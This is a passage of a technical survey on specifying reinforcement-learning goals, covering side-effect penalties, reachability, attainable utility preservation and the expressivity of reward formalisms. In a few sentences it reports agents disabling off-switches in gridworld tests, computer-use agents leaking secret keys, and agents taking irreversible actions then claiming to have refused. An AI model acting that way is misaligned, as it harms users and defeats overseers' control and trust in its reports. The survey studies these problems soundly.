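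For requirements with a time limit, Wang, Roohi and colleagues search for a suitable policy with a form of Q-learning that favours actions whose value is still uncertain. For requirements without a time limit, they choose when to cut off each sample by checking the formula and its negation together. Their method has provable guarantees on its error.

A PCTL formula requiring a return probability of 0.95 would correctly be false in the state from which an attempt to return succeeds with probability 0.1. But because the formula is either true or false, the penalty would jump at the threshold, which tanh avoids. If the true probability of returning is close to 0.95, a small error in the estimate switches the whole penalty on or off, so the argument for convergence no longer applies. The agent would also need to evaluate the formula for every state it might enter, whereas Q-learning on an auxiliary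 task estimates the values of all states together.

PCTL can also express requirements that the agent's policy must satisfy, but finding such a policy is generally much harder than checking whether the start is reachable with a given probability. That check only requires the highest achievable probability of reaching the start from each state. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) notes that finding a policy to satisfy an arbitrary PCTL formula is computationally hard, and undecidable if the policy may depend on history. Even for restricted kinds of formula, the policy may need both memory and randomness. The paper develops a value-iteration method for one class of safety formulas that allows nested probability requirements, and reports that no decidability result exists for that class.

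No one appears to have published an implementation of either the auxiliary-task method or the PCTL variant. The closest working systems are the reachability penalties developed to limit side effects. Skalse and Abate count these penalties among the existing algorithms for modal tasks.

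## Penalising lost options: side-effect measures

A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, and a program that removes a virus from a computer should not delete other files. Researchers call such unwanted changes side effects. Designers can rarely list them all in advance, so several teams have tried a general rule that penalises the agent for losing options it could have kept. A broken vase can't hold flowers, so the rule penalises breaking it even if nobody mentioned vases. This penalty is a modal reward because it depends on what the agent could still do.

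A penalty for making the start state unreachable is the simplest version, but it works badly when the task itself is irreversible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict rule forbids the omelette. A fixed penalty allows it, but once the agent has broken an egg it has nothing more to lose, and may as well break a hundred vases. They therefore give the agent the reward

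r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where s′ is a baseline state that the agent's actual state is compared with, d measures how much the agent has lost relative to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a separate discount factor for reachability. With γᵣ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever getting to y. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

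d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state y. Gains in reachability don't cancel losses.

Suppose a box blocks a doorway. The agent can push the box aside, where it can still be pushed back, or into a corner, where it stays forever. Each push takes one step, and the state records only the box's position. With γᵣ = 0.9, the reachabilities are as follows.

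| From | To doorway | To aside | To corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Aside | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Corner | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is the doorway, where the box would have stayed. The penalties, before multiplying by β, are

- aside: (0.1 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.063
- corner: (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.633.

Without discounting they are 0 and 0.667, because only the corner makes anything permanently unreachable.

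In this example, a penalty based only on the reachability of the baseline state would also favour pushing the box aside. It fails in the gridworld that Krakovna and colleagues used, where the state includes the agent's position, because the agent can push the box back but then ends up on the wrong side of it. Both routes therefore make the start state unreachable and incur the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one and pushes the box into the corner. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer, safer route.

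The relative reachability penalty increases with the amount of damage, but each further loss adds less to it. Suppose a state records which of n vases are intact. Breaking k of them leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ states reachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and about 0.999 for ten, so it gives an agent that has broken ten vases almost no reason to spare an eleventh. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, which could reduce this problem.

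When the transition function is unknown, the agent estimates reachability from the transitions it has seen. It starts by treating every state as unreachable from every other. After each move from s to s′, it updates the shortest known path between every pair of states that the move connects. The method assumes a deterministic environment, and the agent can't be penalised for losing an option it has not yet discovered.

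### What to compare with

A penalty measured against the start state, the most obvious baseline, also counts changes that the agent didn't cause. In a gridworld called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalised for differences from the start state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

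The inaction baseline avoids this problem by comparing the current state with the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The dish would have been eaten anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone. However, this baseline can cause offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the agent gets a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent may keep receiving penalties for the difference. It can end these penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

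The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for only the latest step. Each action is then penalised once, which removes the incentive to offset. But putting a vase on a conveyor belt does no immediate damage, and by the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step. To catch delayed effects, the agent simulates doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compares a weighted average of reachabilities along the two simulated futures.

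Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices with Q-learning over 10,000 episodes, averaging results over 20 random seeds. They scaled performance so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired behaviour. In two of the tests, a badly chosen penalty did worse than no penalty. In Sushi, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, while relative reachability with the start-state baseline scored 0. In the conveyor-belt vase test, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, while discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in both of these tests and in the box test.

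These results show which incentives each design creates, but they are weaker evidence that a designer could use the method without knowing the side effects in advance. The agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, even though the penalty is supposed to save the designer from having to write those preferences down.

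### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason why side effects matter: someone may want the agent to do another task later in the same environment. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for its ability to do an unknown future task,

β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ*(s), with Vᵢ*(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Task i is to reach a particular goal state, F(i) is the probability of that task, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach the goal from s. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. All goal states are equally likely. If the only possible future task were to return to the start, the formula would reward the agent for keeping the start state reachable.

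In this form, the reward encourages the agent to interfere. Suppose the world moves irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. With γ = 0.99, the agent has an incentive to prevent the change unless a future task with state 1 as its goal is at least 100 times as likely as one with state 0.

The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the reward arrives only when both have reached the goal:

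Vᵢ*(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))].

An agent gains nothing by preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway. In a deterministic environment, this value is the smaller of the two agents' separate values. For the box in the doorway, the average is 0.933 if the agent does nothing, 0.87 if it pushes the box aside and 0.3 if it pushes it into the corner. The two pushes lower the average by 0.063 and 0.633, the same as the relative reachability penalties. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds for deterministic environments, and that the baseline policy then maximises the extra reward, so the extra reward gives the agent no incentive to interfere.

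Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a person enters the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person in those cases, and should not break the vase in the other 90%. This requires knowing what would have happened without the agent in this particular run, not on average. A simulator can replay the run with the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

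They tested the reward in Sushi and in four gridworlds with side effects. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In the last two, boxes block the way to coins. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. "Exact" agents computed the future-task reward from stored values, and "learned" agents estimated it with a neural network that takes the current state and a goal state as input.

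| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Start state reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

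The reward for keeping the start reachable helps only in Vase, the one environment where the agent can avoid all irreversible actions. Coins disappear when collected, so in the last two environments the agent can't complete its task without making the start state unreachable. The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The network scaled further but still left about a third of the side effects in that case.

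The experiments improve on the earlier ones in two ways. The agents learned from experience what doing nothing leads to, and β was set to the highest value that still let them do the current task, so choosing it required no knowledge of the side effects.

### The dispute over baselines

The future-task reward again uses a baseline that begins at the start of the episode. Krakovna and colleagues defend this choice with an example. An agent opens a door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase in the house. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. With a baseline from the start of the episode, the agent is compared with one that stayed at home and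 whose vase is intact, so it does have a reason to close the door.

This choice brings back the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt. They reply that closing the door is also offsetting, but a desirable kind, and that the task reward should be designed to distinguish the two. If the agent receives a reward in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once for removing it, the agent loses reward by putting it back. This is reasonable, because designers have to describe the purpose of the task anyway, but a carelessly written task reward can still lead to unwanted offsetting.

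The two baselines also differ in what the agent must remember. The stepwise penalty depends on the latest transition and the transition function, so it fits Skalse and Abate's definition of a modal reward without any change to the state. With a baseline that runs from the start, the agent must also track the time, or the state an idle agent would be in by now.

Both depend on what "doing nothing" means. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing soon leads to a crash, so under the stepwise baseline the agent can spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the car would have been wrecked anyway. Staying on the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving, and nobody has given a definition that suits every task.

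### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, are concerned with a designer who has written the wrong reward and will correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what it needs for the right goal. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalises actions that change how well it could do on them:

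R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected return on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The auxiliary rewards don't need to include the correct one. The hope is that an action that ruins the agent's ability to earn the correct reward usually also changes its ability to earn many others.

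The penalty counts gains as well as losses. If the three reachabilities in the doorway example serve as auxiliary values, the average absolute change is 0.097 for pushing the box aside and 0.667 for pushing it into the corner. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that is about to be switched off can do more if it disables the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that. However, the penalty also applies to improvements that the agent's owner might welcome.

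The agent learns the auxiliary values by Q-learning, at the same time as the values for its main task. Skalse and Abate later outlined a similar method for modal rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that their penalty converges in finite environments if the agent keeps exploring.

They tested the method in five small gridworlds, each with one thing the agent had to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The default agent used 30 random auxiliary rewards, though five were enough in the crate test.

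| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with planning | none |
| AUP with Q-learning only | off-switch |
| AUP with start-state baseline | off-switch, pallet |
| AUP with inaction baseline | vase |
| AUP that penalises only losses | off-switch |
| Relative reachability | off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |

The version that only learns fails the off-switch test because it compares single steps. An agent that does nothing for one step could still disable the switch at the next, so the comparison shows little difference. The planning version uses a model to look nine steps ahead.

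The relative reachability agent in the table used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and absolute differences, so the table doesn't show that AUP measures lost options better than relative reachability does.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. Twenty vases that can each be intact or broken give over a million states and a trillion pairs. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a larger test environment, said that both relative reachability and AUP needed further research before they could handle large, changing environments.

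SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so small disturbances can spread unpredictably. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for building or removing certain patterns and measured how much the agents disturbed unrelated green cells. The score, which the agents did not receive, compares the green cells at the end with where they would have been without the agent.

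The AUP agent used one auxiliary reward instead of many random ones. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to estimate how much of this reward it could obtain, then 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty. The table compares it with an agent trained without a penalty by PPO, a standard policy-gradient method.

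| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | similar | about 75% |

These are useful reductions for a reward unrelated to green cells, but they vary a lot. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP with the same default settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, and the results depended on the levels generated. The researchers also tested the agents on their training levels. Agents with a simpler penalty for any change from the initial state caused fewer side effects than AUP on some tasks, but they earned less reward, and usually none when new cells appeared at random.

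Turner and colleagues don't know why one auxiliary reward was enough, or why four or eight did worse. They suggest that destroying patterns lowers the attainable return for most rewards at once. The extra computation was modest, at about eight GPU-hours per run instead of six.

### A penalty is not a prohibition

The start-state instruction allows no exceptions, but a large enough reward can outweigh these penalties too. In the doorway example, the two pushes differ by 0.57β in penalty. If the corner route gives 2 more reward, the agent takes it whenever β is below about 3.5.

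Relative reachability also gives the start state no more weight than any other. Suppose a robot starts in a dock whose door locks behind it when it leaves, and every other state remains as reachable as before. Without discounting, the robot loses one state out of |S|, so the penalty is β/|S|. With 10,000 states and β = 300, the largest value that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the penalty is 0.03, while reaching the goal in their Sushi and box tests was worth 50. A penalty this small would hardly deter the robot from breaking the instruction. Putting all the weight on the start state fixes this, but brings back the omelette problem.

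Raising the penalty's weight, λ, can stop the agent from doing its task. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the goal is worth 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never reaches the goal. In SafeLife, agents with a high enough λ stopped moving.

The strict version is still worth having where it is possible. Turner and colleagues prove a bound which implies that if the agent can always get back to the start with certainty within k steps, then for any reward between 0 and 1 per step, its best available return is at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) lower than it was at the start. With γ = 0.97, the highest possible return is 33.3, and the loss is at most 8.8 if getting back takes 10 steps. If it takes 100 steps, the bound is 31.7, which guarantees very little. They add that irreversible changes often make it impossible to keep the start reachable.

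### Recent work on irreversible actions

Research from 2025 and 2026 often measures lost options differently from earlier work. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), the agent checks whether it returns within K steps to the state where it took an action, and raises or lowers its estimate of that action's reversibility accordingly. This method needs no model and little memory, but it measures how often the agent returns under its current behaviour rather than whether it could return.

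Another problem is whose options count. If a robot locks a room and keeps the key, its owner loses access to the room but the robot does not. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measures how well people can attain their possible goals. The measure is 1 for a goal a person has attained and 0 for one that is out of reach.

Traps also remain a serious problem for agents that learn without resets. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested many kinds of learning agent on eight robot-manipulation settings whose reversibility they could adjust. As irreversible states became more of a hazard, agents without resets consistently got stuck and stopped learning, while agents that restarted after each episode kept improving. A safety mechanism could accurately predict which states were recoverable, but its predictions mostly helped only when the agent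 could still avoid the trap.

The same concern applies to language models that operate computers. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) checked for side effects in some of its tasks and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often caused harm while making progress. One agent could upload a project to a code-sharing site and leak a secret key stored in its files. Relative reachability could in principle penalise the leak, since nobody can make the key secret again, but only if the state recorded who knows the key. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that some agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

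Current methods for such agents borrow from the older penalties without computing them exactly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability as background but studies training on examples of actions the agent must not take. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps AUP's comparison with a cautious default action but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers. It also adjusts the penalty's weight after each observed failure or success. This method doesn't need to estimate what the agent could achieve on each auxiliary reward, but its penalty measures lost options only if the overseers' scores do.

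## Comparing the richer formalisms

Researchers have proposed many ways to specify goals besides Markov rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms. Each is a family of objectives, such as all those defined by a Markov reward and a discount factor.

An environment is a Markov decision process without the reward and discount factor, both of which the designer chooses. Formalism A can express formalism B if, in every environment, A can produce every policy order that B can. A single environment where B can produce an order that A can't is enough to prove that A can't express B. Subramani and colleagues consider only finite environments and stationary policies, because these are what common algorithms such as Q-learning handle. For all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, they determine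 whether the first can express the second, and they show the results in a diagram.

The table lists the formalisms from the top of the diagram down, with equally expressive ones in the same row. A trajectory distribution gives the probability of each trajectory a policy can produce.

| Formalism | Equally expressive formalisms | Directly above |
|---|---|---|
| Any ranking of policies | – | the next two rows |
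| Any function of the policy | – | functions of the trajectory distribution |
| Any ranking of trajectory distributions | rankings of visit frequencies; rankings of several expected returns | functions of the trajectory distribution |
| Any function of the trajectory distribution | functions of visit frequencies; functions of several expected returns | the next three rows |
| Expected value of a function of the trajectory | expected value of a function of one or several returns | reward machines, LTL, limit-average rewards |
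| Regularised objectives | – | Markov rewards |
| Outer nonlinear rewards | – | Markov rewards |
| Reward machines | – | Markov rewards |
| LTL | – | – |
| Limit-average rewards | – | – |
| Markov rewards | – | – |

### Five formalisms that do not replace one another

Regularised objectives, outer nonlinear rewards, reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards can each express a task that none of the other four can. Subramani and colleagues prove this pair by pair, but a single task for each formalism can show that all four others fail to express it.

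A regularised objective adds to each step's reward a term that depends on the agent's action probabilities in that state. Designers often use this term to encourage randomness, but they can also use it to discourage randomness. Suppose the agent chooses once among three actions, and the designer wants it to commit to one, no matter which. The term can count the actions that have zero probability, which gives 2 for any pure choice, 1 for a mixture of two actions and 0 for a mixture of three. Reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards all average a value over trajectories, so if the three pure choices tie, every mixture ties with them.

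An outer nonlinear reward applies a function f to the expected return, so policies with the same expected return get the same score. It fails on this task too. If the three actions have different rewards, some mixture of all three has the same expected return as the middle action alone. If two actions have the same reward, mixing them gives the same expected return as either alone.

Outer nonlinear rewards work well for limits on averages. Suppose a courier makes two trips, each by either a fast route that breaks one parcel or a slow route that breaks none. The owner accepts any policy that breaks at most one parcel on average, and has no other preferences. The designer can make the expected return equal the expected number of broken parcels, and set f to 1 for expected returns of at most 1 and to 0 for higher ones. Of the four policies that fix a route for each trip, only the one that breaks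 both parcels is unacceptable. A regularised objective has a separate term for each trip, so if the three acceptable policies tie, the fourth ties with them. A value averaged over trajectories can rank these four correctly, but it fails when the courier chooses each route by tossing a fair coin. That policy is acceptable because it breaks one parcel on average, but it breaks both a quarter of the time, so its average value is lower than that of a policy that breaks none.

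A reward machine gives rewards that depend on a small memory, which events update. It can express the preferences of the diner who orders a main course and then a wine, even when the state doesn't record the course. Suppose fish with white wine is worth 2, meat with red is worth 1 and any mismatch is worth 0. The machine remembers the course and rewards the wine accordingly. LTL can't express this goal because it gives each trajectory only a 0 or a 1, and the goal has three levels. A limit-average reward fails because it depends only on the long run, and everything is the same after dinner. A regularised objective has one term for the course and one for the wine, so it can't favour white after fish and red after meat. An outer nonlinear reward fails because it values policies with equal expected returns equally. If p is the probability of fish and q the probability of white, those policies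 lie on straight lines in p and q, but the diner is indifferent along curves.

LTL scores a policy by the probability that a formula is true. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and performs check A, B or C on each visit, and the goal is to perform all three checks eventually. A stationary policy succeeds with certainty if it gives each check a positive probability in at least one room, and otherwise it fails with certainty. No reward machine can reproduce this jump, because with discounting a tiny change in the policy changes the score only slightly. Regularised objectives and limit-average rewards fail because they have a separate term for each room. Doing A in one room and choosing B or C by coin toss in the other succeeds, as does swapping the rooms, but doing A in both rooms or tossing the coin in both fails. Separate terms would give the two successful policies the same total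 score as the two failing ones. An outer nonlinear reward fails because it gives the same score to any two policies with the same expected return. Among policies that act the same way in both rooms, if the checks have different rewards, doing only the middle one has the same expected return as some mixture of all three. If two checks have the same reward, shifting probability from one to the other can turn failure into success without changing the expected return.

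A limit-average reward scores a policy by its long-run average reward per step. Suppose that at each step an agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or leave for a workshop, where it does one of three jobs forever. The jobs give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step. A policy that never leaves scores 0. Any policy with a positive probability of leaving at each step eventually leaves, so its score depends only on the job. LTL has too few levels to rank these four outcomes, and reward machines can't represent the jump in score between never leaving and almost never leaving. A regularised objective can represent the jump, but it discounts the future, so the gap between two jobs shrinks the longer the agent waits, when it should stay the same. With an outer nonlinear reward, the expected return for every job approaches the return from waiting forever as leaving becomes less likely. Each of the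 three jobs would need its own range of expected returns next to that value, but only two ranges fit, one above it and one below.

### How reward machines work in practice

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives a fuller example. An agent must find equipment, mine gold or platinum, and take the ore to market without stepping into a trap. The reward machine changes state when the agent finds the equipment and again when it finds ore. It gives a reward only at the market, 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. Once the environment's state includes the machine's state, the reward is Markov, and Q-learning converges to an optimal policy. The agent can use each observed step to update its estimates for every machine state, as in stock editing.

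A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can store a running total only if the total takes finitely many values, as it does in a task with a fixed number of steps.

Ordinary reward machines also can't represent random rewards, such as those caused by changing ore prices. Corazza and colleagues let the machine output probability distributions instead of numbers. They prove that two machines lead to the same optimal policy for expected return if their rewards always have the same means, but a risk-averse agent would also need to know how widely the rewards vary. Their method for learning such a machine from experience requires noise that has a known limit and doesn't hide the difference between rewards with different means.

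### Expected utility, variance and CVaR

Subramani and colleagues call expected utility of the return "inner nonlinear Markov rewards", because it applies a function f to each trajectory's return before averaging. They prove that it can express the expected value of any function of the trajectory. The designer chooses a reward and a discount factor that give every trajectory a different return, so f can map each return to the desired value for its trajectory. For example, if the two actions in a one-state environment have rewards of 0 and 1, and γ = 0.1, the digits of a return such as 1.011… give the agent's actions in order.

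This use of f has little to do with risk aversion. The decoding function can jump wildly, and a computer with finite precision loses the later digits. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest repeating the comparison with continuous or increasing functions. A designer who wants a concave utility of a particular return uses only a small part of what this formalism allows.

The comparison doesn't discuss variance or CVaR, but both depend only on the distribution of returns, so they are functions of the trajectory distribution. They don't fit any formalism lower in the diagram. The earlier one-decision examples rule out expected values of trajectory functions. For variance, the environment that shows the agent a coin toss and then offers 0 or 2 also rules out regularised objectives, because a score with one term for heads and one for tails can't rank both zero-variance policies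 above the other two. For CVaR, the same problem arises with the two equally likely rooms where the agent collects 1 with probability p or q. At α = 1/2, the CVaR of the return is the larger of 0 and p + q − 1. This ranks the four deterministic policies as nested CVaR did, so a score with separate terms for the rooms can't match it.

Outer nonlinear rewards cannot express variance or CVaR goals when the agent chooses once among guaranteed returns of 0, 1 and 2. Every pure choice has zero variance and every mixture has more, so the argument about committing to one of three actions applies to variance. For CVaR at α = 1/2, only the probability of picking 0 matters among policies that pick 0 less than half the time and pick 0 or 1 at least half the time. Ranking these policies correctly requires equal rewards for picking 1 and picking 2, but then always picking 1 ties with always picking 2,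 which has a higher CVaR.

Functions of several expected returns can express both goals, but they may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, that would be 400 reward functions. Subramani and colleagues doubt that designers could specify or optimise so many in practice.

The continuity and independence axioms bear on whether goals this high in the diagram are reasonable. When only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of trajectory distributions that can't be expressed as an expected value must violate at least one of these axioms. Someone who accepts both therefore has no need for variance or CVaR. The Allais choices violate independence, so anyone who stands by them has a reason to go beyond expected values.

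### One environment at a time

The definition of "can express" allows a different specification for each environment. Under this definition, modal rewards are no more expressive than Markov rewards, because every modal reward is contingently equivalent to an ordinary one. They are more expressive only when the same specification must apply to many environments.

This test doesn't check whether a single objective can express a goal across different environments. The earlier policies X and Y go to different states and stay there. The modal reward for keeping the start state reachable ranks them in opposite orders in environments 1 and 2, but any fixed objective from the 17 formalisms ranks them the same way in both. Even an explicit ranking of policies has this limit, because a list that puts X above Y does so in both environments.

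The test also obscures one advantage of LTL. The formula for "reach the goal without passing through a bad state" stays the same whatever the slip probability, whereas the penalty in a Markov reward on the original state has to change with it.

The restriction to stationary policies matters too. A stationary policy's visit frequencies determine its trajectory distribution, which is why rankings of visit frequencies are so high in the diagram. This is not true of policies with memory. Suppose one diner tosses a coin to choose the dish and always orders the matching wine, while another also tosses a coin but always orders the wrong wine. Both order each dish and each wine half of the time, so their visit frequencies are identical, but their undiscounted scores under the reward machine are 1.5 and 0. Subramani and colleagues show that their negative results still hold when policies may have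 memory, but leave several of the other comparisons open.

### Lexicographic rewards

Some goals give one concern absolute priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. Such a preference violates continuity, which requires that for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. Suppose an excellent outcome and a mediocre one are both safe. A gamble between the excellent outcome and the disaster is worse than the mediocre outcome if disaster has any chance, and better if it has none, so no such gamble is exactly as good as the mediocre outcome.

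In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences that satisfy all the axioms of expected utility except continuity have utilities that are lists of numbers. The lists are compared lexicographically, by the first number that differs. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when there is one disastrous outcome. The first is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the expected utility, with disaster counted as 0.

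They extend this to tasks with many steps by assuming that past events don't affect preferences about the future. If the rest of the task is worth (u₁, u₂), then adding a safe step in front of it, with reward r and discount factor γ, gives

(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂).

Since 1 + u₁ is the probability of avoiding disaster, the agent's rewards count only if it stays safe to the end. A reward of 5 now counts as only 4.5 if there is a 10% chance of disaster later.

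These goals are rankings of trajectory distributions, and in general no function that assigns each policy a number can replace such a ranking. Subramani and colleagues prove this with two successive choices. Policies with a higher probability p of the right first action are better, and the probability of the right second action only breaks ties. If a function scored every policy consistently with this ranking, the scores for each p would span an interval, and no two of these intervals would overlap. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, but there are more values of p than rational numbers.

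Lexicographic rewards still don't make an agent risk-averse, because they keep the independence axiom. If actions a and b have utility lists u_a and u_b, choosing b with probability p gives u_a + p(u_b − u_a). The first entry where the lists differ decides which action is better, and if b is better, a higher p is always better. Lexicographic rewards therefore can't rank a mixture above or below both pure choices, so they can't express variance or CVaR objectives. Concave utility satisfies independence, but it usually makes the agent's next preferences depend on past gains, which violates the assumption about the past. If neither option risks disaster, an agent with ordinary returns in its second entry prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a sure 5.

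In return, lexicographic goals are easier to plan for than limits on averages. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, whereas the courier with a limit of 0.3 broken parcels has to randomise. But the proof requires every discount factor to be below 1, so it doesn't directly cover the formula above, whose safety entry has a discount factor of exactly 1.

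Strict priority is also hard to use when the agent has to estimate probabilities. A one-in-a-billion difference in estimated safety outweighs any reward, even if it is only an estimation error. A 2015 algorithm by Kyle Wray and colleagues reduces this problem by allowing some slack in each objective, but it gives up strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, and that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known environment.

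### The goals side by side

Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their diagram is practical to optimise in general, but they don't study the trade-off between expressivity and practicality. Abel and Ho treat expressivity as only one question about a goal language, and note that Markov rewards are well suited to dynamic programming. The table therefore also lists practical requirements. "No" means that a Markov reward on the original state fails in at least one environment, though it may work in others.

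| Goal | Can a Markov reward state it? | Formalism that can | Memory needed | Knowledge of the environment needed to state it | Algorithm with guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, undiscounted | no, with a fixed discount factor | expected utility of the return | none | none | yes |
| Other concave utility | no | expected utility of the return | running total, sometimes also the time | none | yes |
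| Mean-variance | no | function of the trajectory distribution | running total, and the time if there is discounting | none | local optimum; global in special cases |
| CVaR | no | function of the trajectory distribution | running total, starting from a target | none, but the best target depends on the environment | yes, up to rounding error |
| Limit on average damage | no | function of one or more expected returns | none, but the agent may have to randomise | none | yes, by linear programming |
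| Task where order matters | no | reward machine | the machine's state | which events matter | yes |
| Avoiding disaster above all | no | lexicographic reward | none | which events are disastrous | yes, under extra conditions |
| Start state always reachable | one environment at a time | modal reward | none | transition function, known or learned | yes if known; unproven if learned |
| Side-effect penalty | one environment at a time, with a stepwise baseline | modal reward | none with a stepwise baseline | transition function, including what happens if the agent does nothing | in small environments |

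### Learning rewards from people

Designers often learn a reward from human judgements instead of writing it by hand. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips this way. Subramani and colleagues point out that many such methods fit a function that takes a single transition and outputs a number. This assumes that a Markov reward can express what people want. If people are risk-averse or care about what is possible, the model is misspecified, meaning no setting of its parameters is correct.

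People's preferences between pairs of finished trajectories don't reveal risk aversion. Someone with square-root utility and someone who cares only about the mean both prefer a return of 11 to 5, and 5 to 0. A learner that recovers the return correctly from these answers will gamble on 11, although the person with square-root utility wants the sure 5.

Asking people about gambles helps, but a Markov reward can still generalise wrongly. Suppose the person with square-root utility takes the sure 5, and the learner fits a reward of √5 for receiving 5 and √11 for receiving 11. If the agent then faces the same choice ten times in a row, without discounting, maximising the learned reward means taking the sure 5 every time. The person receives 50 in total, for a utility of 7.07. Gambling every time gives a higher expected utility, 7.31, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over ten gambles.

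When people care about what is possible, a learner trained only in environment 1 may learn to penalise staying in state y, which is wrong in environment 2. Collecting judgements in both environments doesn't solve this if the learner sees only the trajectories, because people will approve of a trajectory in one environment and object to it in the other.

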